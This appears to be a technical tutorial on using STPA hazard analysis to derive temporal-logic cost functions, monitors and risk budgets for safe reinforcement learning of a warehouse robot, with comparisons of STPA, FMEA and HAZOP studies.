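**Losses and hazards.** The stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent, and the analysts derive the hazards. For the robot, the losses might be injury to a person (L-1) and damage to goods or equipment (L-2). Two hazards are then:

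- H-1: the moving robot is closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance [L-1];
- H-2: the load falls from the robot [L-1, L-2].

The brackets link each hazard to its losses, and every later entry has a similar link. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are hard to see in a longer list.

The analysts draw the **control structure**, which shows the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. In a warehouse, for example, a supervisor sets routes and speed limits, the policy commands speed and steering, and the motors and brakes carry out the policy's commands. The scanner and wheel sensors report to the policy, and incident reports go to the supervisor. Each controller also has a process model, which is its information about what it controls, such as "the aisle is clear".

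A hazard analysis produces a list of **unsafe control actions**. For each command, the analysts look for contexts in which a hazard results from any of four cases: the controller does not give the command; it gives the command; it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops the command too soon or continues it too long. They assume the worst surroundings, and they list an action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work.

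**Loss scenarios.** The analysts then ask why a controller would give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might have no effect.

The analysis also produces requirements as it proceeds. Analysts invert each unsafe control action, as they do each hazard, to get a requirement, and they use the scenarios to write more detailed requirements for components, procedures and tests. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, gives a sentence pattern for each kind of unsafe action, such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E".

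### The brake command

The policy brakes by asking for a speed below the current one. Applying the four questions to that command gives this table:

| How braking is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The policy does not brake when a person is in the robot's path | H-1 | The policy shall brake when a person is in the robot's path |
| Given | The policy brakes hard while the robot carries a tall load that can tip | H-2 | The policy shall not brake harder than the load can bear |
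| Too late | The policy starts to brake when the gap is already shorter than the stopping distance | H-1 | The policy shall start to brake before the gap shrinks to the stopping distance, 1.4 metres at full speed |
| Stopped too soon | The policy releases the brake before the robot has stopped, with the person still ahead | H-1 | The policy shall keep braking until the robot has stopped |

Each entry in the second column pairs an action with a situation, which are also the two arguments of a cost function $c(s_t, a_t)$.

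The second row is the one that a designer thinking about collisions would probably leave out. Imagine a stack of bins 2 metres tall and 0.3 metres deep, evenly filled and not strapped down. It begins to tip when the deceleration exceeds

$$g \times \frac{\text{half the depth}}{\text{height of the centre of mass}} = 9.81 \times \frac{0.15}{1.0} \approx 1.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The robot normally brakes at 2 m/s², so an ordinary stop can throw the stack forwards, towards the person the robot is stopping for.

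The second and third rows also interact. If the policy limits braking to 1 m/s² with a tall load, the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop from full speed, as it would with worn pads. It must then brake earlier or stay below about 1.5 m/s so that it can still stop within 1.4 metres. If somebody steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres ahead, a robot at full speed with a tall load has no good action left. The risk has to be reduced beforehand, by slowing down near the ends of shelves or strapping the bins.

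The first row covers several scenarios. The scanner's beam may pass over somebody kneeling at a low shelf. The policy may have trained in a simulator where everyone walked upright. A supervisor may have raised the speed limit to 3 m/s without anyone recalculating the stopping distance, which would now be 2.85 metres. Or the policy may command the brake correctly, but the wheels slide on a wet floor.

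Analysts often neglect causes that lie in training. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two of the papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Qi and colleagues argue that the root cause of a learned component's failure may lie in its data, architecture or training, and that watching the component fail in use cannot fully reveal that cause.

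For the second row, the scenario step exposes a gap in the robot's inputs. The robot's state includes position, speed and scanner readings, but not the height or shape of the load, so neither the policy nor any cost function of that state can distinguish dangerous hard braking from safe hard braking. The robot needs another sensor, or a message from the system that assigns the bins.

### What a component-by-component analysis finds and misses here

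An FMEA of the same robot would examine the brake, scanner, wheel sensors, motors, battery and computer. It would find that worn pads lengthen the stopping distance, that a dirty scanner lens hides a person, and that a slipping wheel sensor reports the wrong speed. These failures account for part of the table's first and third rows, and a mechanic could act on them right away. STPA reaches them only in its last step, where a hurried team may record "brake failure" and go no further.

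The tipping load, however, has no row in the table because no component fails: the brake delivers its specified 2 m/s², the scanner detects the person, the policy reacts in time, and the bins are sound. The table also omits the speed limit that is set too high, if the robot obeys it.

A good analyst can extend the method to failures in which nothing breaks. Sulaman and colleagues used a version of FMEA for software that counts incorrect behaviour as a failure. An analyst using it could list "brakes too hard" as a failure of the policy, but would have to know how hard is too hard for each load, which depends on the combination of brake and load rather than on either component alone. A HAZOP team might identify the same failure with the guideword "more", provided it thinks of loads for which the normal deceleration is already too much.

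### Do the newer methods find more?

According to Leveson and Thomas's handbook, STPA found every cause that the older methods found in all the comparisons done so far, found many more, and took much less time. The best-known examples are in *An STPA Primer* (2013), an earlier tutorial whose evaluation chapter Leveson wrote. A team spent a year on an FMEA of a blood gas analyser, a medical device, and listed 75 hazardous scenarios but missed the one behind a recall. One person using STPA listed 175 in two weeks, nine of which led to the behaviour behind the recall. In a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, experts in several methods each analysed a real nuclear plant design. Only the experts using STPA found a scenario for an accident that had happened on that design.

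The nuclear comparison is the better evidence, because the analysts did not know about the accident. Leveson does not say that the same was true for the blood gas analyser. The count of 175 against 75 is also hard to interpret, since one analyst may count as five scenarios what another counts as one.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment. They did not invent STPA, but their research group at the University of Stuttgart included a developer of software for it. Their 21 students, most with little experience of safety analysis, formed three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The groups had two hours of training in each method and wrote a joint list of safety requirements after each task. The averages were:

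| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which normally means the share of everything there is to find, but their total included only what the three methods reported. The three shares add up to 1, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total counted duplicates separately. The column is best read as a comparison of list lengths. STPA's lists were about a third longer than FMEA's and took about a quarter more time. The requirement types came partly from a scheme in Leveson's book, which may favour STPA, her method. The differences in list length were statistically significant, but each average is based on only three lists.

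Sulaman and colleagues wanted to compare the methods independently because STPA's developers had done much of the earlier testing. One of them had already applied STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system. A second, with 20 years in industry, applied FMEA to the same system without reading the first analysis. They estimated that the two analyses took about the same time. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA.

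The paper's diagram shows 13 hazards that both methods found, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. Its detailed list instead leaves 11 for STPA alone, because it pairs 11 STPA hazards with 13 FMEA entries (two of the STPA hazards match two entries each). In that list, only STPA found that the car might brake unnecessarily, while only FMEA found that the switch from automatic to manual braking might fail, an entry that shared the highest risk priority number in the analysis. Each method had only one analyst, so the comparison can't show whether the differences come from the methods or the analysts. But the FMEA-only hazards do contradict the handbook's claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find.

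Heikkilä and colleagues, at the Finnish research centre VTT, made the comparison closest to the warehouse. They studied driverless carriers that move shipping containers on roads shared with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. A team of three researchers used STPA and a separate team of two used HAZOP, both working from an agreed description of the system. The two analyses took a similar time and found mostly similar scenarios, though the researchers did not count them. They attribute the similarity to the prompts, because HAZOP's usual guidewords closely resemble STPA's four questions and many hazards of autonomous machines concern the timing or order of commands. They thought STPA had an advantage in cases where the system works as designed and still causes harm, and because it states the context for each danger.

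None of these researchers invented the methods they compared, and they found much smaller differences between methods than the *Primer* does. STPA probably does find more when the danger comes from interactions between parts that each work correctly, as with the tall load. For other hazards, the choice of analyst may matter as much as the choice of method.

### Were the older methods ever tested?

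The *Primer*'s introduction argues that few of the older methods have been evaluated scientifically, though most are more than 50 years old. Independent authors largely support this. Shebl and colleagues knew of no earlier formal test of whether an FMEA's outputs are valid. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no earlier experiment that compared FMEA with fault trees. Some experiments on the older methods compare one variety with another. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, for example, 18 people from industry and universities used ordinary fault trees and a newer modular kind, and the number of correct solutions did not differ significantly.

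FMEA has done poorly when researchers have checked it against actual events. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 reported incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were doses that the patient never received. "Omission" is the first guideword in SHARD, and "not given" is the first question in STPA, so either method would at least have prompted the teams to consider missed doses. The teams' likelihood scores also bore little relation to how often staff reported each kind of failure, although incident reports are incomplete.

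STPA has not had many tests of this kind either, and a lack of evidence for its rivals is not evidence for STPA.

### Would another analyst get the same answer?

Scores for the same failure vary a good deal between people. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 possible failures in treating lung cancer. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, likelihood or detection differed by more than 5 points on a 10-point scale. The staff then met and agreed on common scores, but a different group might have agreed on different ones.

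When the same analysts applied STPA to the same system twice, their results were only weakly to moderately consistent. A repeat analysis is therefore likely to produce a noticeably different table, and a cost function written from one table may lack a term that the other would include.

A full analysis also takes time that people may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed analyzing 19 processes and completed 8 of the analyses. Seven of the other 11 were not completed because the participants were too busy.

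Combining several people's work can improve a hazard analysis. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon tested a method they had helped to develop. Individual participants did poorly, but their pooled analyses were significantly more valid. Some of the "false alarms", risks that were absent from the experts' reference list, also proved credible on review. Merging the two lists from the collision-avoidance study gives 30 distinct hazards, compared with 22 from the STPA analyst alone and 19, counted the same way, from the FMEA analyst.

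## How can a hazard table be turned into a cost function?

Before the brake table can supply a cost at every step, somebody has to translate its four rows into conditions that software can check. The translation has five steps:

1. Split each unsafe control action into a controller, a command, a type (such as "not given" or "too late") and a context.
2. Express the context in variables that the training system can measure.
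3. Write a formula that holds as long as the agent avoids the unsafe action.
4. Attach a monitor, a small program that checks the formula at every step and emits a cost when the agent breaks it.
5. Record which hazard the cost serves.

Safety engineers worked out the first three steps for conventional software, and reinforcement learning researchers worked out the fourth. The last step is record-keeping, which lets a reader trace a number in the code back to the injury it is meant to prevent.

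### From sentences to formulas

Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, gives the example "Operator provides open train door command when train is moving". The controller is the operator, the command is to open the door, the type is "provided" and the context is the moving train. To find contexts systematically, Thomas lists the variables the controller has information about and their possible values. An automatic door controller has five variables: the train's motion, its position at the platform, whether there is an emergency, whether someone is in the doorway, and the door's position. Their values can be combined in 324 ways, partly because each variable can also be "unknown". Thomas's table for the open command needs only five rows, since most variables make no difference in most contexts.

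The value "unknown" matters in the warehouse too, because dust can block the scanner. If the monitor treats a missing reading as an empty aisle, it assigns no cost to driving while the scanner is blocked. The cautious choice is to treat a missing reading as a person in the aisle.

The contexts in the brake table need more precise definitions. "In the robot's path" can be defined as the strip of floor that the robot would sweep under its current steering command, out to 1.8 metres. This length is the 1.4-metre stopping distance at full speed plus the 0.4 metres that the robot covers in two steps. Because the strip follows the steering, the cost function does not penalise a robot for failing to brake when it steers around somebody. With a tall load and braking limited to 1 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 2.4 metres and the strip to 2.8. Deciding whether a load is tall requires the height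 and depth of the stack, which the system that assigns the bins has to send.

With those decisions made, letters can stand for the conditions:

- $P$: a person is in the path;
- $N$: a person in the path is nearer than the stopping distance at the current speed;
- $M$: the robot is moving;
- $B$: the action asks for a lower speed;
- $L$: the load is tall enough to tip;
- $H$: the action asks for a deceleration above 1.5 m/s², the tipping limit.

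Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences of steps. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", while $\neg$, $\wedge$ and $\rightarrow$ mean "not", "and" and "implies". *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) gives a formula for each type of unsafe control action, and the paper's open-source tool generates the formulas from an STPA table. The simplest formula, $G(\text{context} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{command})$, is for a command that is unsafe to give in a particular context. For the tall load, this becomes $G(L \rightarrow \neg H)$.

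A "not given" row can require the controller to send the command at every step while the context lasts, or just at least once before the context ends. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the weaker requirement because the stronger one already rules out acting late and stopping early. For the robot, the cost function can apply the stronger requirement inside the stopping distance, where every step without braking is dangerous, and use the two timing rows for the rest of the path.

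Petzold and von Hanxleden count a command as "too late" unless it comes on the first step of the context. *FSTPA-I*, by Asare, Lach and Stankovic, allows a time window, because a controller has to sense a change before it can respond. In their example, a computer must switch off a power source within a set time after somebody opens its door. The robot also needs a window, because otherwise a single false reading would count as a violation. At full speed, it can wait at most two steps before the gap shrinks from 1.8 metres to 1.4.

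Write $W$ for "waiting", meaning $P \wedge M \wedge \neg B$: somebody is in the path, and the robot is moving and not braking. The brake table then becomes:

| Unsafe control action | Formula | Memory needed | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not brake inside the stopping distance | $G((M \wedge N) \rightarrow B)$ | None | H-1 |
| Brakes too hard with a tall load | $G(L \rightarrow \neg H)$ | None | H-2 |
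| Brakes too late | $G\,\neg(W \wedge XW \wedge XXW)$ | A counter | H-1 |
| Releases the brake too soon | $G((P \wedge M \wedge B) \rightarrow X((P \wedge M) \rightarrow B))$ | A flag | H-1 |

The third formula forbids three waiting steps in a row. The fourth requires a robot that is braking for a person to keep braking at the next step, unless it has stopped or the person has left the path.

Specialists get such formulas wrong. Petzold and von Hanxleden show that Abdulkhaleq and colleagues' earlier formula for "too late" rejects a run in which the controller acts immediately. Used as a cost, it would penalize the robot for braking on time, so training would discourage braking. Testing each formula on a few short, hand-written sequences, some safe and some unsafe, would catch this kind of mistake before training starts.

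Whether a command comes too early depends on the context at the next step. Petzold and von Hanxleden could not build a rule for the "too early" type into a controller because that context is not yet known when the controller must act. A training cost can be applied one step later, so a monitor that stores the last command can penalize it once the context has changed.

### Why the monitor needs a memory

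The rule on late braking depends on history, like the rules that Low and Kumar's network learned, so a cost function $c(s_t, a_t)$ of the robot's ordinary state cannot express it. Suppose the robot is 1.4 metres from somebody, at full speed, and does not brake. It is still within its two-step allowance if the person has just stepped out, but it has broken the rule if the person has already been in the path for two steps. The position, speed, scanner reading and action are the same in both cases, so no function of them can return 0 for one and 1 for the other.

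A finite automaton can add the missing history to the state. It has a small set of internal states and a rule for moving between them. The automaton for late braking has four states, numbered 0 to 3. Each waiting step moves it up by one until it reaches 3, and any other step returns it to 0. State 3 has a cost of 1. The rule about releasing the brake needs only a flag that records whether the robot was braking for somebody at the previous step.

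Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe the general construction. They build the cost from three functions:

$$c(s_t, a_t) = G_C\big(D_C(T_C(s_t, a_t))\big).$$

The translation function $T_C$ turns the environment's state and the agent's action into a symbol, here "waiting" or "other". The recogniser $D_C$ uses the symbol to move the automaton to its next state, and $G_C$ assigns a cost to that state. Quint and colleagues also give the automaton's state to the policy as an input. Otherwise the policy would incur costs that depend on something it cannot observe, and could only learn an average level of caution across the automaton's states.

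Agents given this extra input committed fewer violations on nine of twelve Safety Gym tasks than agents trained by the standard method, but often earned less reward. These results are weak evidence that memory helps, because the automaton in those tasks recorded the distance to the closest obstacle, which the robot's sensors already measured.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests rules that depend on history. A simulated robot crosses coloured zones under rules such as avoiding blue until it has visited green. A constrained learner with no memory of the zones it had visited earned the highest reward, 23.2, but had a violation cost of 57. Two versions with LTL monitors earned 17.9 and 18.6 while keeping to the rules. Training with monitors took only 4 per cent longer than ordinary training.

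### Charging for commands and charging for hazards

Suppose the robot approaches a person standing in the aisle, keeps its full speed for four steps, then brakes. The table shows the robot's total cost under the rows for H-1, and what the total would be if the hazard itself also had a cost, $G\,\neg(M \wedge N)$, which adds 1 for every step the robot moves inside its stopping distance.

| Time | Gap | Action | Automaton state | Cost from the rows | Cost from the hazard |
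|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.8 m | Keeps speed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 1.6 m | Keeps speed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 s | 1.4 m | Keeps speed | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 s | 1.2 m | Keeps speed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4–0.9 s | 1.0 m, shrinking | Brakes | 0 | 0 | 1 per step |

The robot hits the person at about 1.3 m/s. The rows add only 3 in total to its cost, because they apply to commands and the robot gives the right command from 0.4 seconds on. The hazard's own cost adds 7.

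The hazard's cost also covers a danger that the rows miss. If somebody steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead and the robot brakes at once, it incurs no cost under the rows. It still incurs the hazard's cost, which it can avoid only by driving more slowly near the ends of shelves. A cost function for H-1 should therefore include both costs. The overlap is useful because a robot that has come too close incurs a higher cost for keeping its speed than for braking.

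Without a hazard table, a designer might have written a single rule that assigns a cost of 1 at each time step when a person is nearer than 1.4 metres. In the collision above, this rule would give about the same total as the hazard's cost, but it fails in other situations. If somebody walks up to a parked robot and stands beside it for a minute, the rule assigns a total cost of 600, and the policy can stop the cost from growing only by driving off with a person at the robot's side. The fixed distance also doesn't account for speed. A robot travelling at 1 m/s needs 0.45 metres to stop, so it incurs a cost even when it passes people safely. If its speed limit rises to 3 m/s, it needs 2.85 metres to stop at that speed and incurs no cost until it is much too close. The rule also ignores the tipping load, which can fall when the nearest person is still 1.5 metres away.

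### Costs from probabilistic formulas

The formulas above require good behaviour at every step of every trip, which no learned policy can promise. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, attach a required probability to the formula and derive the cost from it. In one of their tasks, an agent follows a randomly moving particle as closely as it can without colliding with it. With one collision allowed, the requirement is

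$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.85}(\Box\,\phi), \qquad \phi = (\text{distance} \ge 0.1) \;\vee\; (n \le 1).$$

The box means "always", like $G$, and $\vee$ means "or". $n$ counts the collisions so far, where a collision is any step on which the distance is below 0.1. The formula means that the agent must have at least an 85 per cent probability of finishing a 50-step episode with at most one collision.

The cost of a step is 0 if the state it leads to satisfies $\phi$, and 1 otherwise. Take an episode in which the agent comes too close on steps 10, 20 and 30. After step 10, $n$ is 1, so the second half of $\phi$ holds and the step costs nothing. Steps 20 and 30 satisfy neither half and cost 1 each. The episode's total is 2. Belzner and Wirsing prove that the total is zero exactly when the episode satisfies the formula, so the learning problem becomes

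$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\text{total cost} = 0) \ge 0.85.$$

This differs from the usual limit on expected cost. An episode with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 20 count the same against the 85 per cent, and the size of the cost only guides learning.

Since a learner can only estimate the probability from the episodes it has seen, Belzner and Wirsing also require 98 per cent confidence in the result. They start by treating every probability as equally plausible. After $s$ satisfying and $v$ violating episodes, their belief about the true probability follows a $\text{Beta}(s+1, v+1)$ distribution, and at least 98 per cent of that distribution must lie above 0.85. If there are no violations, 24 episodes are enough. Raising the required probability from 0.85 to 0.9999 at the same confidence would take about 39,000.

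In the particle task, the share of episodes that satisfied the rule settled just above the required 85 per cent, and the agent earned more reward in the episodes that broke it. In a second task, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. There the share rose well above the required 90 per cent, because reaching the target quickly also made a collision less likely. A designer who requires 85 per cent should therefore expect to get about 85 per cent when breaking the rule earns extra reward.

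### Yes-or-no costs and graded costs

All the costs so far are indicators, which are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Berducci and Grosu use one indicator for each safety requirement and end an episode at the first violation. The expected total cost is then the probability of failure, discounted over time, so a designer can set the cost limit as a probability. The total can't be read this way if the warehouse robot can break the same rule several times on one trip.

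Signal temporal logic extends LTL to real-valued measurements, so it can measure severity, which an indicator cannot. *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the form of the logic's basic conditions as $f(x) \ge 0$. For H-1, $f$ could be the gap minus the stopping distance while the robot moves. The smallest value of $f$ during a trip is then the formula's robustness, $\rho$, which is the margin by which the robot kept the rule, or broke it if the value is negative.

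Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, combine an indicator with the robustness:

$$C' = \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\rho < 0] + \frac{1-\alpha}{U}\,\min\big(\max(-\rho, 0),\, U\big).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the fixed part of the cost, and $U$ caps the graded part. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $U = 1$ metre, an intrusion of 1 centimetre has a cost of 0.505 and one of 40 centimetres has a cost of 0.7. The fixed part keeps the cost of small violations from falling close to zero. Severity also matters in testing. When Cho and colleagues applied a learned rule for peg insertion to holes at new angles, 63 per cent of the runs broke the true rule, but mostly by very little. They attribute part of the high rate to the multiplier method, which lets a policy trade small violations for reward.

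Indicators also provide no signal before a violation. Quint and colleagues add a cost when the agent moves closer to a violation and subtract it when the agent backs away. In the automaton for late braking, for example, each waiting step might add 0.25, and braking might subtract the total. Because these changes cancel out, the method is meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In their Safety Gym experiments, it improved reward at a given level of cost only when the penalty weight was small.

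In the warehouse, an indicator suits the tipping load because a stack either falls or stays up. A graded cost suits H-1 because a deeper intrusion means a faster impact. The records should include the indicator for both hazards, since a count of violations is easier to check than a sum of graded costs.

### One sum or several costs

Zhang and colleagues give each rule a weight and add the weighted costs into a single total with a single budget. The problem with a sum is that a policy can offset more of one hazard with less of another. If near misses and falling loads each have a cost of 1 and the budget is 10, a policy that drops ten loads and has no near misses is as acceptable as one that has ten near misses and drops no loads. Different weights would change how many near misses offset one falling load, but they would still allow the offset.

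Separate costs with separate budgets prevent it and also make the trained agent easier to understand. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a high final multiplier on a cost means the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce that cost. If the multiplier for falling loads is high, the operator learns that strapping down the bins would probably speed up deliveries.

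Each cost needs its own budget and estimate during training, and rare violations give the learner little data for that estimate. One cost for every row of a full STPA table would be unmanageable, but an STPA hazard list is short, so one cost per hazard is a sensible compromise. The costs for the three H-1 rows and for the hazard itself are then summed into one, and the tall load has a separate cost.

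### When to block an action or change the design

A cost discourages an action, but the agent can still take it. If the budget is zero, designers can block the action instead. Quint and colleagues let the agent choose an action, advance the automaton one step to check whether that action would break the rule, and if so, substitute the agent's next-best action. This guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, as long as a permitted action always exists. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) describes a gentler version, which adds a calculated correction to the agent's action.

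The tall load is a good candidate for a block. The motor controller can cap the deceleration at what the load can bear, and braking more gently is always possible. The cap also works well with the cost for H-1, because a robot that cannot brake hard with a tall load will come too close to people until the policy learns to brake earlier. The policy can learn this if the load is part of its state.

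Forcing the robot to brake is riskier, because blocking an action helps only if the replacement is safer. In Zhang and colleagues' driving simulator, a filter replaced imminent unsafe actions with fallbacks such as hard braking. The filtered agent had a collision rate of 0.41, compared with 0.26 for an agent with no safety measures, and Zhang and colleagues blame its sudden stops. They trained each method only three times, and all the agents drove badly, with the best completing 24 per cent of its route. Senczyszyn and colleagues add that blocking works for known hazards but is less effective against behaviour that nobody anticipated during design.

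In some contexts, no action is safe. In Thomas's tables, these are the contexts marked hazardous both with and without the command. If there is an emergency on a moving train, opening the doors is dangerous and so is keeping them shut. His answer is a new procedure in which passengers move to other cars while the train stops, and the doors open only after it has stopped. In a nuclear plant with a ruptured pipe and inadequate backup cooling, closing the main steam valve cuts off the only working cooling, but leaving it open may spread contamination.

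The warehouse robot faces the same kind of conflict when it carries a tall load at full speed and somebody steps out just ahead. If the designer leaves the conflict in the cost function, the learner will choose whichever violation has the lower penalty. Whether the robot hits the person or drops bins on them will then depend on numbers that nobody intended for that purpose. The designer can remove the conflict through a redesign, such as strapping the bins down. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies the same idea to requirements that no existing controller can enforce reliably. For example, if pilots are unreliable at checking distances, designers can add an automatic warning.

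A reasonable order is to look for a redesign first, then block actions where a safe alternative always exists, and use costs for the remaining hazards. These mostly involve behaviour that needs planning, such as how fast to approach a blind corner. No simple rule covers every such case, and learning is most useful there.

### Hazards that the translation cannot reach

A monitor can assign a cost only to what it can detect. If the scanner's beam passes over somebody kneeling at a low shelf, a monitor that uses the scanner reports a cost of zero. In a simulator, the monitor can use the person's true position instead. The policy still cannot detect the person, so the most it can learn is to slow down wherever people often kneel. It needs a better sensor to stop for a particular person.

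Other hazards arise after the policy has given the right command. Thomas's list of causes includes slow or faulty actuators, missing inputs and conflicting commands from another controller. On a wet floor, the wheels slide even though the policy braked in time. The costs derived from the table's rows don't penalize this, but the cost for the hazard itself does, and it may teach the policy to drive more slowly everywhere, even on dry floors. If a supervisor raises the speed limit without recalculating the stopping distance, the cost function will also be wrong, and more training will not correct it.

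People's reactions are harder still. Workers who discover that the robot always stops for them may start walking in front of it, and every extra stop is another chance for a load to tip. Somebody pushing a trolley behind the robot may run into it when it brakes. A designer can write a cost for either event once somebody has thought of it, but training usually takes place in a simulator, where people react to the robot this way only if the designer has modelled their reactions. Without such a model, the cost stays low throughout training and rises only when the robot starts work among real people.

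## How should budgets and penalty weights be set?

A monitor can count how often the warehouse robot comes too close to somebody, but a person still has to decide how often to allow it. The most defensible way to set a budget is to start from a rate of harm that people will tolerate and convert it into a number the learner can use.

### From a tolerable injury rate to a budget

Suppose that one injury per million hours of driving is tolerable. Call each step on which the robot moves inside its stopping distance from a person an intrusion, and suppose that one intrusion in a thousand injures somebody. Both figures are illustrative. The tolerable rate of intrusions is then

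$$\frac{10^{-6}\ \text{injuries per hour}}{10^{-3}\ \text{injuries per intrusion}} = 0.001\ \text{intrusions per hour}.$$

The robot takes 36,000 steps an hour, so the rate per step is $p = 0.001 / 36{,}000 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-8}$. With a cost of 1 per intrusion and a discount factor of 0.99, the budget is

$$d = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t p = \frac{p}{1-\gamma} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-6}.$$

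The discounted sum is 100 times the intrusion rate per step, so $d$ is roughly the chance of an intrusion in the next ten seconds. A designer who raises $\gamma$ to 0.999 also has to raise $d$ tenfold to allow the same intrusion rate.

The derivation assumes that each intrusion lasts one step. The collision traced in the previous section had a total cost of 10, counting both the unsafe commands and the hazard. If that is typical, the budget for the same number of events is $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$.

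It also assumes that intrusions are equally likely at every step. If they cluster around a delivery point a minute into the trip, discounting almost removes them from the total, and a policy can meet the budget while intruding far too often. An undiscounted limit per trip avoids this. For a five-minute trip of 3,000 steps, that limit would be about $8.3 \times 10^{-5}$.

Falling loads injure people too, so the two hazards have to share the tolerable injury rate. An equal split halves the budget for intrusions.

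The least certain input is the share of intrusions that injure somebody. If it is one in a hundred, the budget falls tenfold. The share also depends on the policy, because an intrusion at 2 m/s is more dangerous than one at walking pace. A learner that halves the number of intrusions but doubles their speed may meet the budget but still injure more people, so the designer has to estimate the share again after training.

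### What a benchmark's budget of 25 means

In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set an undiscounted budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. At ten steps a second, the same budget would allow the warehouse robot 900 unsafe steps an hour, which is 900,000 times the rate derived above.

Ray and colleagues did not propose this number as a tolerable rate for a real machine, but it is still in use. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark of the same kind, classifies a policy as safe when its cost per episode stays below 25.

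Researchers choose such limits to make differences between algorithms visible. Li and colleagues report that researchers typically scale the limit to the difficulty of each task. When Li and colleagues applied a limit of 20 to all their tasks, every method earned almost no reward on two of them, so the methods couldn't be ranked there. A limit can also be too loose to have any effect. On two of the easiest CRAX tasks, an agent that ignored costs still stayed within the limit.

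These benchmarks can show which algorithm keeps to a given limit, how much reward it loses by doing so, and how far it exceeds the limit during training. For example, Tomilin and colleagues tested one standard method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and found that lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. The experiments don't show whether any method would work at a limit nearly a million times smaller.

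However, Zhang and colleagues report that when the budget is close to zero, the agent often either stops improving or exceeds the limit. Intrusions would also be rare in the training data. A policy exactly at the warehouse limit intrudes once in 36 million steps, while Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps in total, in batches of 30,000. About one batch of that size in 1,200 would contain an intrusion. In the others, the measured cost would be zero, which gives no basis for adjusting the multiplier.

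A simulator can help by skipping the time the robot spends in empty aisles. If the robot meets somebody 20 times an hour, the tolerable rate is one intrusion in 20,000 encounters. If each encounter lasts five seconds, 10 million steps contain 200,000 encounters, and a policy at the limit would intrude about ten times. That gives the learner a little data to learn from, provided the simulated people behave like real ones. Confirming the rate in a real warehouse would take a great many hours of testing.

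### Averages and rare catastrophes

A policy that is nearly always safe but occasionally causes severe harm can still meet a budget on expected cost. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that such a budget treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones, and they propose a measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps.

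Other limits can also tell these apart. Take the two policies from the first section, which both spend an average of one step per trip too close to somebody, and add a third:

- the steady policy spends 1 step too close on every trip;
- the rare policy spends 100 steps too close on one trip in a hundred, and none on the others;
- the occasional policy spends 12 steps too close on one trip in twenty, and none on the others.

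| Limit | Steady | Rare | Occasional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 1 | 1: passes | 1: passes | 0.6: passes |
| No trip above 10 | 1: passes | 100: fails | 12: fails |
| At most 2% of trips above 10 | 0%: passes | 1%: passes | 5%: fails |
| Average over the worst 5% of trips of at most 15 | 1: passes | 20: fails | 12: passes |

The limit in the second row applies to every trip, so the policy must stay within its budget with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) studies this kind of limit and describes it as much stronger than a limit on the average or on the worst cases. It is also hard to guarantee in an aisle where someone may step out from behind a shelf.

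The third row is a chance constraint. It counts bad trips regardless of how bad they are, so it would still admit the rare policy if the bad trip contained 1,000 unsafe steps instead of 100. The fourth row limits conditional value at risk, which *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as a common risk measure in finance. The rare policy's figure would rise from 20 to 200 if the bad trip contained 1,000 unsafe steps. But this limit admits the occasional policy, whose bad trips are five times as common.

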